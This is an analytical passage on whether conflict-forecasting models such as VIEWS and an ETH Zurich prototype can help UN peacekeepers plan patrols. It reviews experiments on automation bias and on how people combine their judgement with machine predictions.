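PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on the project's work in 2025, documents no case in which a peace operation used a VIEWS forecast to make an operational decision. Such use may have gone unrecorded, since PRIO says that because of political sensitivities it is "rarely made privy" to how organisations use the forecasts. It does know that the British, German and Canadian governments use them, including for internal planning.

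The report says that the VIEWS team gave presentations to peace missions and, in December 2024, led a session at a workshop for the office of the UN special envoy for Yemen. About a dozen people took part. The aim was to give UN staff practical tools to support the peace process, but the report does not say whether they used the forecasts afterwards. The envoy's office is a diplomatic mission, so even if it did use them, that would be little evidence of how a force commander would place patrols.

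The report's other figures show interest in VIEWS but not whether it influenced decisions. In 2025, more than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data from a UN humanitarian data platform. PRIO gave itself the highest rating for strengthening its partners' capacity for early warning and action, on the grounds that VIEWS is the leading public system and free to use. Availability is a weak basis for that rating, since a mission can download a forecast without using it.

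### Prompting questions or triggering a response

A mission could use a forecast to prompt questions. When the estimate for a district rises, analysts would ask what has changed, which inputs caused the rise and whether local contacts have noticed anything. This approach suits models that are often wrong, since a false alarm leads only to a few telephone calls. Analysts can also learn from mistaken forecasts. If the estimate rose because of a battle across a border, for example, they will know to check for that next time.

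To ask good questions, staff need some idea of why the model produced its estimate. This favors a simpler model if it is only slightly less accurate, though an explanation can affect how much people trust a forecast even when it is wrong. The greater weakness of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to act after the questions are asked. The mission in Juba had weeks of accurate warnings and still did not prepare.

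The alternative is to agree on a response in advance and start it automatically when the forecast passes a threshold. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with VIEWS on such a scheme for food crises, which would use a conflict index to help release money early. The scheme draws on parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed level, without a damage assessment. It had not started at the time of PRIO's report on 2025, so there are no results to judge.

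A set response has advantages for a peace operation. Contingents could consult their capitals about the plan months before they had to carry it out. A commander who followed the plan would have less reason to fear blame for a wasted patrol, and one who departed from it would have to explain why. The mission would also find it harder to ignore districts without influential allies at headquarters.

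But sending soldiers differs from releasing money, which may still do some good if the expected food crisis never comes. A patrol sent to the wrong village leaves another unprotected and may drive over a bomb on the way. VIEWS forecasts are also public, so an armed group that knew the threshold could work out where the patrols would go and attack somewhere else. The threshold would also need regular checks, because a change to the model can move a district across it even when conditions there haven't changed, and VIEWS has recently rebuilt the software that produces its forecasts.

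A mission could avoid most of these problems by requiring an inquiry after every flag and letting commanders decide whether to send troops. In the example with 20 flagged areas, an analyst would have to contact someone in each area within a day, record the answer and send it to the commander who assigns the patrols. The commander could refuse a patrol only after someone had checked. In some areas nobody will answer the telephone, and one of the ten patrols may have to go there to find out why.

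## Forecasting tools built with troop-contributing states

The developers of public forecasting systems choose which places, periods and types of violence their models predict, and a mission has to work with those choices. A tool developed with the UN and its member states could instead be designed around a decision that a mission has to make. The main example is a Swiss project, although Switzerland contributes more expertise than infantry to the UN.

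### The ETH Zurich project

In 2021, the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich and the UN Operations and Crisis Centre in New York began research on an event-prediction system for peacekeeping. *Peering into the future of conflict prevention with predictive peacebuilding* (Heilprin, 2025) describes it for GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science. The researchers combine machine learning with event records that peacekeepers collect. Duursma was working at the ETH Zurich center when he and Karlsrud called for this approach in 2020.

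The Center says it aims to lay the foundation for software that helps missions process data and make decisions. Experts and machine-learning models would both use the platform, but the public descriptions do not explain how they would divide the work. For example, an analyst might correct a duplicate record, and the model would then revise its estimate. If the analyst could also change the estimate itself, say from 20 to 5 percent, the platform would need to keep both figures so that the mission could later check which was more accurate.

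The project focuses on deep learning, which uses neural networks to pass data through several layers of simple calculations. The team does not appear to have published the design of its network, but a basic one would estimate the probability of an attack in one district and one week like this:

*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*h* + *c*))

Here *x* is a list of numbers from recent records, such as how many abductions and troop movements the mission logged in each of the past eight weeks. *W* and *b* are weights that combine these numbers in different ways, and the first line sets any negative result to zero. This lets the network represent conditions such as "abductions matter only if troops have moved recently". A deep network repeats the first line several times, using each *h* as the next *x*. The second line uses more weights, *v* and *c*, to turn the final list into a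 probability, *p*. Training adjusts all the weights until the probabilities fit the past records as closely as possible.

The second line is a logit model, like the one Duursma and Read used in Darfur. They chose its inputs, such as violence in a neighbouring locality, whereas a neural network learns its own combinations of inputs. The network may find a pattern that no analyst thought to test, but an analyst may then struggle to see why an estimate has risen.

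A network also needs many examples. Suppose a mission has three years of weekly records for 200 districts, and armed groups kill civilians in 2 percent of district-weeks. That makes 31,200 district-weeks, but only 624 with a killing. A network with 100,000 weights could largely memorise those 624 cases, including any errors in them, and then do badly on new ones. Pooling records from several missions would supply more examples, but missions often classify incidents differently.

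The Center calls deep learning on conflict-event data a new research area with little existing work. It set out to learn whether the strengths of neural networks in other fields carry over to this data. HydraNet, also a neural network, did well on public data about deaths, which gives some reason for optimism. However, UN records differ from that data because their contents depend heavily on where peacekeepers go.

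### What is known about the tool's progress

On 18 July 2023, Switzerland's ambassador to the UN, Pascale Baeriswyl, told the Security Council that ETH Zurich was developing a prototype AI-assisted analysis tool for the crisis centre. The text of her speech, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), presents the tool as a way to explore AI's potential for peacekeeping, especially for protecting civilians and peacekeepers. Heilprin later wrote that Baeriswyl had cited the partners' progress, but Baeriswyl gave no results and did not claim that any mission was using the prototype.

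Baeriswyl also said that AI must be human-centred, meaning that ethical considerations should guide its development and use and that responsibility for it should stay clear. Human-centred design more narrowly means building a tool around its users' tasks and limits and testing it with them repeatedly. A tool could meet her standard but fail this one if, for instance, a clearly responsible officer had to rely on a screen he could not interpret. Baeriswyl also warned that AI would give peacekeepers poor advice if its data did not represent the environment where they worked, which is a real risk for a model trained on peacekeepers' records.

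The most recent public account of the tool's status, the ETH Zurich Foundation's *For technology-based social innovation* (December 2024), lists it among "existing and planned projects" with the UN without indicating whether it already existed. The foundation's *ETH and the United Nations* dates the wider partnership behind this list to 2023, two years after the forecasting research.

The team does not appear to have published a paper on the model, test results, a user study or a field trial. It may have shared results privately with the UN, since the records are sensitive. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model does better than a list of last month's violent districts, or whether any commander has seen one of its forecasts.

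Another project on the Foundation's list would place doctoral students inside UN organisations so that they better understand the UN's needs and processes. The list does not connect this project with the forecasting tool, but the tool's developers could learn a lot from the notes of a student who spent a month with a mission's patrol planners.

### An illustration: choosing next week's patrols

The following example of human-centred design is invented. A sector commander must choose patrols for the coming week.

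The designers begin by watching how staff plan patrols. They spend three weeks at sector headquarters and learn that only five of the commander's twelve patrols are free, because the other seven must escort convoys or guard a bridge. Staff have to request fuel and interpreters by noon on Wednesday, so a forecast that arrives on Thursday is too late to use. One contingent's government does not allow it to stay out overnight. The internet fails most afternoons, and officers call several villages by different names from those in the database.

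Before the visit, the designers had planned an interactive map of the whole sector. They now see that the commander needs a single page on Tuesday evening, which staff can print, comparing the places that the five free patrols could reach. Part of it might look like this:

| Place | Chance of an attack next week | Recent evidence | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market town | 12 in 100 (likely range 9 to 15) | Patrols confirmed two cattle raids in the past ten days | None known |
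| Mining village | 12 in 100 (likely range 3 to 30) | One caller reported armed men | No patrol for six weeks, and the telephone mast is down |
| River crossing | 4 in 100 (likely range 2 to 6) | A patrol on Sunday saw nothing unusual | None known |

A map coloured by probability would show the town and the mining village in the same colour, but they need different kinds of patrol. Soldiers would go to the town to deter raiders whose methods they already know. They would go to the mining village largely to find out whether there is a threat at all, so they should take an interpreter and allow time for conversation. The last column also keeps the commander from misreading a lack of reports. No reports from the river crossing is some evidence of calm because a patrol was there on Sunday, but no further calls from the mining village may only mean that nobody can get a signal.

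The ranges reflect only how much the model's estimate might vary given the records it has, so they cannot account for a false report that everyone believes.

The commander records a reason for each decision. Suppose she sends a patrol to the mining village but not to the town, because a liaison assistant has told her that the town's herders and farmers settled their dispute on Friday. She turns down a fourth location because she has no vehicle fit for the road. The developers can learn from the first refusal, since the model lacked a relevant fact. The second is unrelated to the forecast and should go to mission support. If the software offered only "accept" and "reject", the developers would count a shortage of vehicles as a disagreement with the model.

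A commander should also give a reason when she accepts a forecast. An entry such as "Two traders told the patrol leader the same thing" shows that she had evidence besides the forecast, which "The model rated it high" does not. A sector where most entries cited only the model would deserve closer review. The entry has to take less than a minute, or busy staff will copy the previous week's. It must also leave out anything that could identify an informant. If commanders expect an inquiry to use their entries against them, they will write whatever seems safest.

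The designers then test the page with twelve officers from the contingents that would use it. Each officer plans patrols for 20 past weeks without knowing what happened next, ten with the forecast and ten without. The designers vary which weeks come with a forecast, so that the easy weeks are not all in one group. They measure how long the planning takes and how many of the places later attacked would have had a patrol. They also deliberately introduce an error by entering one raid twice.

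Suppose the officers cover 30 percent of the attacks without the forecast and 38 percent with it, but only two of the twelve notice the duplicate raid. The forecast seems to help on average, but most of the officers are not catching its mistakes. The designers might print the date and source of each report side by side, then repeat the test with different officers. Even a good result would not prove that the forecast helps in the field, because a replay cannot show how attackers would have reacted to the patrols, and officers in a test are rarely as tired or rushed as they are on a mission. The designers would next need to run a trial in a single sector.

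### When headquarters chooses the tool first

UN headquarters often chooses a tool before deciding how it will be used, and Sarfati found that this leaves mission staff to improvise. She recommends that the UN develop a theory of change, an explanation of how a technology is supposed to produce the result the UN wants. Planners would start with a long-term protection goal and work backwards to the technology.

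In the patrol example, the goal is fewer attacks on the places the sector can reach. To achieve this, the commander has to choose better patrol destinations, so she needs a comparison of the options by Tuesday evening. Planners who start from the goal might find that a weekly round of calls to twenty village contacts would serve her as well as a model. They would have little reason to consider that alternative if headquarters had already bought the model.

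Some mission staff have built tools for their own work, knowing what they needed. Staff in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan used Power BI, Microsoft's software for displaying data, to make dashboards similar to the Mali mission's. Sarfati reports that these were relatively effective, and that the Mali mission found its own helpful in advising its leaders.

But such tools depended on the willingness and skill of individual staff, and the UN had not standardised them across missions. When Sarfati wrote, the mission in Mali was preparing to close, and she warned that its practices and lessons could disappear with it. Headquarters can maintain a tool for years and move it between missions, but it is far from the people who plan patrols. Mission officers know the task well but may leave within months. The UN could combine some of these advantages by maintaining the database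 and testing procedure centrally while letting each mission adapt the display.

The ETH project is hard to judge by Sarfati's standard. Its UN partner is the crisis centre in New York, which does not command troops, and a forecast that helps the centre brief senior officials may be of little use to someone choosing five patrols. The public descriptions mention experts and peace missions but no specific decision that the tool should improve. The researchers also started with a technique, deep learning, and tested whether it would work on event records. That is a reasonable way to start research, since a display is useless if the forecast contains no useful information. It would be a poor basis for deployment unless somebody first identified the users and watched them work.

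### The EU's early-warning system

The European Union's diplomatic service runs the EU's conflict early-warning system with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two main elements as identifying countries at risk of instability and violent conflict, and preparing joint conflict analyses, in which different parts of the EU pool what they know to guide early action. Staff also write country briefs and carry out horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change.

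The system combines statistical estimates of risk with the judgement of people who know the country. An estimate can draw officials' attention to a country, and analysts then have to explain what is happening there and what the EU might do about it. UN missions could divide the work in the same way, but they would have to work faster, because EU officials can take weeks to analyse a country, while the sector commander has until Wednesday noon. The EU's unit of analysis is also far too large for planning patrols.

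On 19 March 2025, the system's staff helped hold a workshop in Brussels on fitting such tools to policy needs. It had 124 registered participants, mostly from EU institutions, along with researchers, international organisations and several member states. In the organisers' survey of participating policymakers, most respondents regularly used quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. They mentioned limited access to data and tools, a lack of training, and doubts about data quality. They were also short of time and wanted tools that fed into the reports and briefings they already had to write.

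People who attend a workshop on conflict data are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate how much EU officials use such data. The barriers would presumably be worse for a battalion's staff, who have less reliable internet and no scientific service to call on. A survey can show that officials lack time, but it would probably have missed the fuel deadline in the patrol example, because nobody would have thought to ask about it.

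The participants wanted quantitative models combined with qualitative analysis and expert judgement, and wanted developers to be open about models and data. They also suggested sorting problems by who could solve them, which is sensible in peacekeeping. A data scientist can fix a confusing display but not a broken telephone mast, and only a mission's leaders can decide who may see a forecast.

Another proposal was to add chatbots based on large language models to the usual dashboards. An officer could then ask in French why the estimate for a district had risen. However, the chatbot might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the forecasting model's calculation. To guard against this, it should base its answer on the model's inputs and show the officer the records behind them.

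Some policymakers resist algorithmic decision-making, according to one session at the workshop. Some of this resistance may be under-reliance, which means disregarding a machine's output when following it would have led to a better decision. But an official who distrusts a forecast of new conflict in a peaceful country may have good grounds, because such conflicts are hard to predict, according to the same session. Developers should find out which forecasts people reject, and why, before they treat the resistance as a problem to overcome.

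### States that build tools and states that send troops

Most of the states behind these tools send few soldiers to UN missions. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Schweizer Engagement am UNO-Hauptquartier in New York* (2025) reports that the government decided in May 2025 to let the army post up to 25 officers to UN headquarters and other UN sites, while a single infantry battalion has several hundred soldiers. In Germany, the armed forces' university in Munich hosts the Center for Crisis Early Warning, which helped develop an index of current risks from climate and conflict. The index, released in October 2024, provides quarterly data for areas within countries. VIEWS is based in Norway and Sweden, and ShapeFinder's developers work in Ireland.

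The largest contingents come from outside Europe. Nepal, Rwanda, Bangladesh and India have each supplied thousands of uniformed peacekeepers in recent years, and the infantry in Juba and the patrol near Ogossagou were also non-European. India did help pay for Unite Aware, which displays data but does not forecast, and several European states have sent battalions to Lebanon. But the public accounts of the ETH project mention no partner among the largest troop-contributing countries.

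Mistakes in a conflict forecast endanger the soldiers who act on it more than the developers who built the model. A false alarm may send soldiers from Bangladesh or Rwanda on a six-hour drive along a mined road, while developers in Zurich or Oslo only have another error to study. The soldiers' officers also know things the developers need to learn, such as which roads flood and how long a patrol can safely stay in one place. If the officers join the project only when the software arrives, the developers will already have chosen the period, area and type of event that it forecasts.

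The intelligence unit in Mali kept its reports on a system that most of the mission's troops could not use. A UN-owned forecasting tool would avoid NATO's classification rules, but other barriers would remain. Sarfati found that some mission staff had difficulty accessing SAGE, and that troop-contributing countries may lack suitable equipment. For a contingent without that equipment, a printed page is more useful than a dashboard that needs a fast connection. The page can also give the forecast and the age of the evidence without reproducing the original reports, which would make it easier to share information while protecting sources.

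Duursma and Karlsrud point out that new technology requires specialists to manage the data, and that all staff need to better understand how to check and use it. Contingents rotate often, so a mission that trains officers only after they arrive will spend much of its effort replacing the skills of people who have just left. National peacekeeping centres could teach the subject before deployment, with money and instructors from the states that build the tools. Science|Business' *UN-ETH Partnership gaining momentum* reports similar needs in the wider partnership between ETH and the UN: more money for further projects after the initial funding, continuing knowledge transfer and a local presence. The article suggests closer involvement of the UN's headquarters in Geneva, but for patrol planners a local presence would have to mean somebody at the mission.

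How well a model reads text depends partly on which languages its developers had data in. *CEHA* (2024) presents a dataset meant to fill a gap in resources for the Horn of Africa, where people speak Somali, Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and many other languages. It contains 500 online news articles, all in English, which experts on the region labelled by whether each was about a relevant conflict event and, if so, which type. Researchers can use the articles to teach a model how English-language journalists describe violence in the region, but not to test how well it would handle a Somali radio bulletin or a liaison assistant's notes in Amharic.

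An officer who reads English as a third language may misread the display, for example by taking "likely range 3 to 30" to be a number of attackers. The designers could find such misunderstandings by asking officers to explain the display in their own words, in the language they use with their soldiers. They should do this before translating the software, since a literal translation might preserve the confusion.

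A contributing government might reasonably wonder whether a forecast from a European institute reflects European priorities. In a 2023 paper for the United Nations University, quoted by Heilprin, the political anthropologist Eduardo Albrecht argues that member states could speed up the adoption of predictive tools by agreeing on shared calibration parameters through the UN. If governments agreed on how to check calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 20 percent happen about one time in five, they would not have to rely on the developers' assurances.

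Troop-contributing states could not rely on their own contingents' experience to judge the model, because a single contingent sees too few attacks. Suppose a company watches ten areas for six months, and each area has a 2 percent chance of an attack in any week. The company will see about five attacks. If the model warns of 75 percent of attacks on average, and its misses are independent of each other, it has about a one in ten chance of missing at least three of those five. In a mission with 20 such companies, about two would see the model miss most attacks and might conclude that it was useless. A few others would see it catch all five and might trust it too much.

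The mission would therefore have to pool the results from all sectors, including missed attacks and false alarms, and share them with every contributing government. An incoming company commander could then start with several years of results from the whole mission, along with the reasons earlier commanders gave for rejecting forecasts in the same ten areas.

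## Experiments on how people use machine predictions

When a commander rejects a forecast, a mission often cannot tell whether the commander corrected an error or ignored a good warning. Experimenters can tell, because they know whether the machine's advice was right. Most of their tasks, such as identifying aircraft or spotting fake hotel reviews, have little in common with peacekeeping. A project in Afghanistan was much closer to a UN mission's work, but it did not test how people respond to a forecast.

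### A UN forecast of vulnerability in Afghanistan

*Advancing early warning mechanisms* (Aras and Westlake, 2025) reports on a pilot project by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's political mission in Afghanistan, where Aras worked in the analysis section. The project aimed to combine human expertise with machine learning. UNDP had already promoted this approach in *Harnessing the Potential of Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023), arguing that crises produce more data than people can follow.

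The project forecast vulnerability, not violence. Its score for each province had four components: economic, financial and environmental vulnerability, and vulnerability in essential services. UNDP experts decided what each component should cover and broke the four down into 12 factors, 49 indicators and 146 more detailed signs. Algorithms did most of the rest. Six types of model, including linear regression and random forests, competed to forecast each of 98 indicators a year ahead, and the researchers kept the best model for each. They then turned the forecasts into a score from 0 to 4 for each component and combined the scores:

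*V* = √(¼ × (*E*² + *F*² + *N*² + *S*²))

*E*, *F*, *N* and *S* are the economic, financial, environmental and essential-services scores. Squaring them gives extra weight to a severe problem in one component. A province that scores 4 on one component and 0 on the others has a *V* of 2 ("high"), whereas a plain average would be 1 ("medium").

The experts' judgement therefore shaped what the models forecast. Nobody received a finished forecast and decided whether to accept it, so the project provides little evidence about whether people rely on forecasts too much or too little.

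Aras and Westlake report an accuracy of 70 to 80 percent. They counted the forecast of an indicator as accurate if its average error was below a chosen percentage of the true value. Overall accuracy was 80 percent with a limit of 30 percent, and 60 percent with a limit of 10 percent. Accuracy differed widely between components. At the 10 percent limit, it was 87 percent for environmental vulnerability but 29 percent for financial vulnerability.

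These scores come from a weak test on unseen data. The researchers had three years of records and tested the models on each year after fitting them to the other two, so some tests used later years to "forecast" an earlier one. They also used this procedure to choose the best model for each indicator. With so many candidates and only three years, some models would have done well by luck. A stricter test would have used a further year, held back until the researchers had made every choice. They published a map of forecast vulnerability for 2024 but did not score it against what happened.

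The study also lacks a simple baseline. Many social and economic indicators change slowly, so copying last year's figures might often have given estimates within 30 percent. Vulnerability cannot be measured directly, so the researchers could check the indicators but not whether a province they labelled "critical" was critical.

In *Data for peace*, an editorial introducing Aras and Westlake's article, Liiv, Verhulst and colleagues (2025) state that blending human judgement with machine learning made the forecasts more accurate. Aras and Westlake report no measured accuracy gain from adding human judgement, and they do not report the comparison needed to measure one, between the combined method, the experts alone and the models alone. They say that conventional machine learning gave no meaningful results, but they attribute this to scarce data and to the lack of past vulnerability ratings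 from which a model could learn.

*Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022) describes tools that helped a UN mediation team manage large amounts of text and look at the conflict in new ways. The team's feedback was very positive, which is a good reason to continue the work, but the team may have liked the tools without making better decisions with them.

### Right and wrong forecasts, accepted and rejected

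Suppose that two officers each receive 100 forecasts of whether an armed group will attack a village in the coming week. Each forecast is a plain yes or no. For both officers, 70 forecasts are right and 30 are wrong, and an officer who rejects a forecast acts on the opposite assumption. The figures are invented:

| | Right forecast accepted | Right forecast rejected | Wrong forecast accepted | Wrong forecast rejected | Correct decisions |
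|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 90 |
| Officer B | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 50 |

Both officers accepted 70 of the model's 100 forecasts, and 70 of the 100 were right. Officer A accepted 17 percent of the wrong forecasts and rejected 7 percent of the right ones, and so judged 90 cases correctly, 20 more than the model alone. Officer B accepted 83 percent of the wrong forecasts and rejected 36 percent of the right ones, and so judged only 50 correctly, no better than chance. A mission that logged only how often its officers accepted forecasts would see no difference between them.

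The rate of agreement also misleads because an officer may have reached the same conclusion before opening the forecast, in which case agreement doesn't show reliance on the model. To tell agreement from reliance, someone has to record the officer's judgment before they see the forecast.

Even the table's third column does not quite measure over-reliance. If the model missed an attack that no other evidence pointed to, an officer who accepted its forecast made no error of judgement. Over-reliance is even harder to judge when forecasts are probabilities, because a week without attacks does not make a 20 percent forecast wrong. Experimenters therefore prefer tasks in which every piece of advice is clearly right or wrong and the participant can check it.

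### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) chose a task from air defence for their experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths.

The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person had to decide from a few features of an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five practice rounds that had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features obscured.

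After each answer, a decision aid recommended an identification, and people could switch or keep their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, for comparison, people received no advice and could not change their answer.

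Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

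The end of that curve is the least certain part. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so few people had a very high score. The 16 percent figure also comes from a fitted curve with a squared term, and the end of such a curve is influenced by the many people near the middle. The unadjusted averages also rise and fall, which supports the general shape but not the exact percentage.

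A person who switched might have been correcting a mistake rather than over-relying on the advice, which was right about half the time. A fall in switching from 25 to 16 percent could mean fewer bad switches, fewer good ones or both. Horowitz and Kahn give a partial answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may have helped these people choose when to follow the advice.

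People who were less skilled at the task also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. A battalion commander who has just arrived in a district may similarly have less reason to resist a forecast than one who has patrolled it for a year.

People followed the AI more readily than the human analyst when the aid was described as still in testing, but they followed the human more when it was described as well tested. Officers in a mission may have to weigh a forecast against a community liaison assistant's report, so how the mission describes each source could affect which one they believe.

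People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the researchers set at random whether the advice was right, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If almost nobody switched when the advice agreed with them, people switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed. The advice had a lot of influence given that it was no more accurate than a coin toss, although the participants did not know this.

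### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure over-reliance, they looked at the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. In these rounds, participants could check its advice against the picture, so accepting wrong advice was an error of judgement. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

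Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend a first answer. The researchers adjusted for skill, but five practice rounds measure it only roughly. The two groups also took the survey three years apart and came from different sets of countries.

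If skill explains the result, training officers to understand AI may help less than making sure they know their districts. The experiment cannot settle this because participants were not randomly assigned military or AI training.

The study's figures on under-reliance are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which they call algorithm aversion. But the totals suggest that these figures include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues count 516 rounds for cadets, close to the total number that should have included AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an AI in four of the nine conditions). If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it.

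A second calculation supports the same conclusion. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets would have had to reject its correct advice nearly nine times out of ten for such rejections to make up 44.4 percent of all rounds. It seems unlikely that they really disagreed with it that often, since they usually identified the aircraft correctly without help. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own first answers.

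Under-reliance can be as deadly as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. For a mission, omission may be the more serious error because there is no warning to question.

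### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Many researchers have run similar experiments in medicine, business and other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well they performed together. To compare results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*:

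*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

*M*₁ is the average score of people working with AI, and *M*₂ is the average score they are compared with. *S* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the scores, and the higher score tends to include some good luck.

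The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
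|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent correct | 73 percent correct | 69 percent correct |
| Identifying birds | 81 percent correct | 73 percent correct | 90 percent correct |

Experiments suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also cannot tell when the AI has misjudged a review, so some of their corrections introduce new errors.

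It is therefore important for a peacekeeping mission to know whether its analysts or its model forecast attacks better. Letting analysts overrule the model should improve decisions if the analysts are better forecasters, but could make decisions worse if the model is. The answer may also vary by district, because analysts may forecast better than the model where they have twenty trusted contacts and worse where they have none.

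Missions are unlikely to let a model send out patrols by itself, so the comparison between people using AI and people alone is also relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. People usually did better with AI than without it. The comparison with either people or AI alone, whichever did better, shows how much accuracy an organisation may give up by having a person make the final decision, as people did in more than 95 percent of the systems.

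Choosing where to send a patrol is closest to what Vaccaro and colleagues call a decision task, in which people pick from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, people working with a machine did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, *g* was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single tool.

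Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results.

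The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so a study of officers using a logit model would not have qualified. The update shows that newer AI has not removed the problem, but the 2024 analysis is more relevant to conflict forecasts.

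Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person review every AI answer. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to show whether this helped. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A mission could try this by having the model rank districts where the mission has no contacts while analysts rank the others.

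A formula can also combine a person's forecast with a model's, so that nobody has to accept or reject either outright. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) presents SAGE (unrelated to the UN database of the same name), a platform on which people combine a model's forecasts with their own judgement. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) describes MATRICS, which gives human forecasters guidance from a machine and then combines their forecasts with the machine's. Both systems came out of a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Forecasting geopolitical events is much closer to conflict forecasting than identifying birds is.

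If a mission's analyst put the risk of an attack at 30 percent and the model put it at 10 percent, an equally weighted average would be 20 percent. With enough past forecasts, the mission could give more weight to whichever had been more accurate. But a fixed formula would be wrong when the analyst had just learned that a ceasefire had collapsed, so the analyst would need a way to give the new information more weight than the formula allows.

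### Explanations, confidence and judging first

Many proposals for better oversight would give people more information about the model. In *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that models that give probabilities without reasons encourage "a quiet deference to machine outputs", but cites no experiment to support this.

He recommends more transparent methods, such as rough sets. A rough-set model groups past cases that had the same recorded conditions. Suppose that abductions rose and a market closed in ten past district-weeks. If an attack followed in all ten, the model treats those conditions as a definite warning. If an attack followed in none, the model rules out an attack. If an attack followed in four, the model classifies the conditions as uncertain, and an analyst can look up the ten cases to see how those four differed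 from the other six.

An analyst could question such a model more easily than a neural network, but people might not defer to it any less. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That result is also exploratory, and the tools that gave explanations may have been better designed in other ways.

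These analyses measured performance, which can stay the same when deference changes. Officer A in the invented example made 90 correct decisions. Suppose the forecasts start to come with explanations, which persuade this officer to accept the five right forecasts that the officer used to reject, along with five more wrong ones. The officer still makes 90 correct decisions, but accepts ten of the 30 wrong forecasts instead of five. An experiment that measured only correct decisions would show no effect from the explanations.

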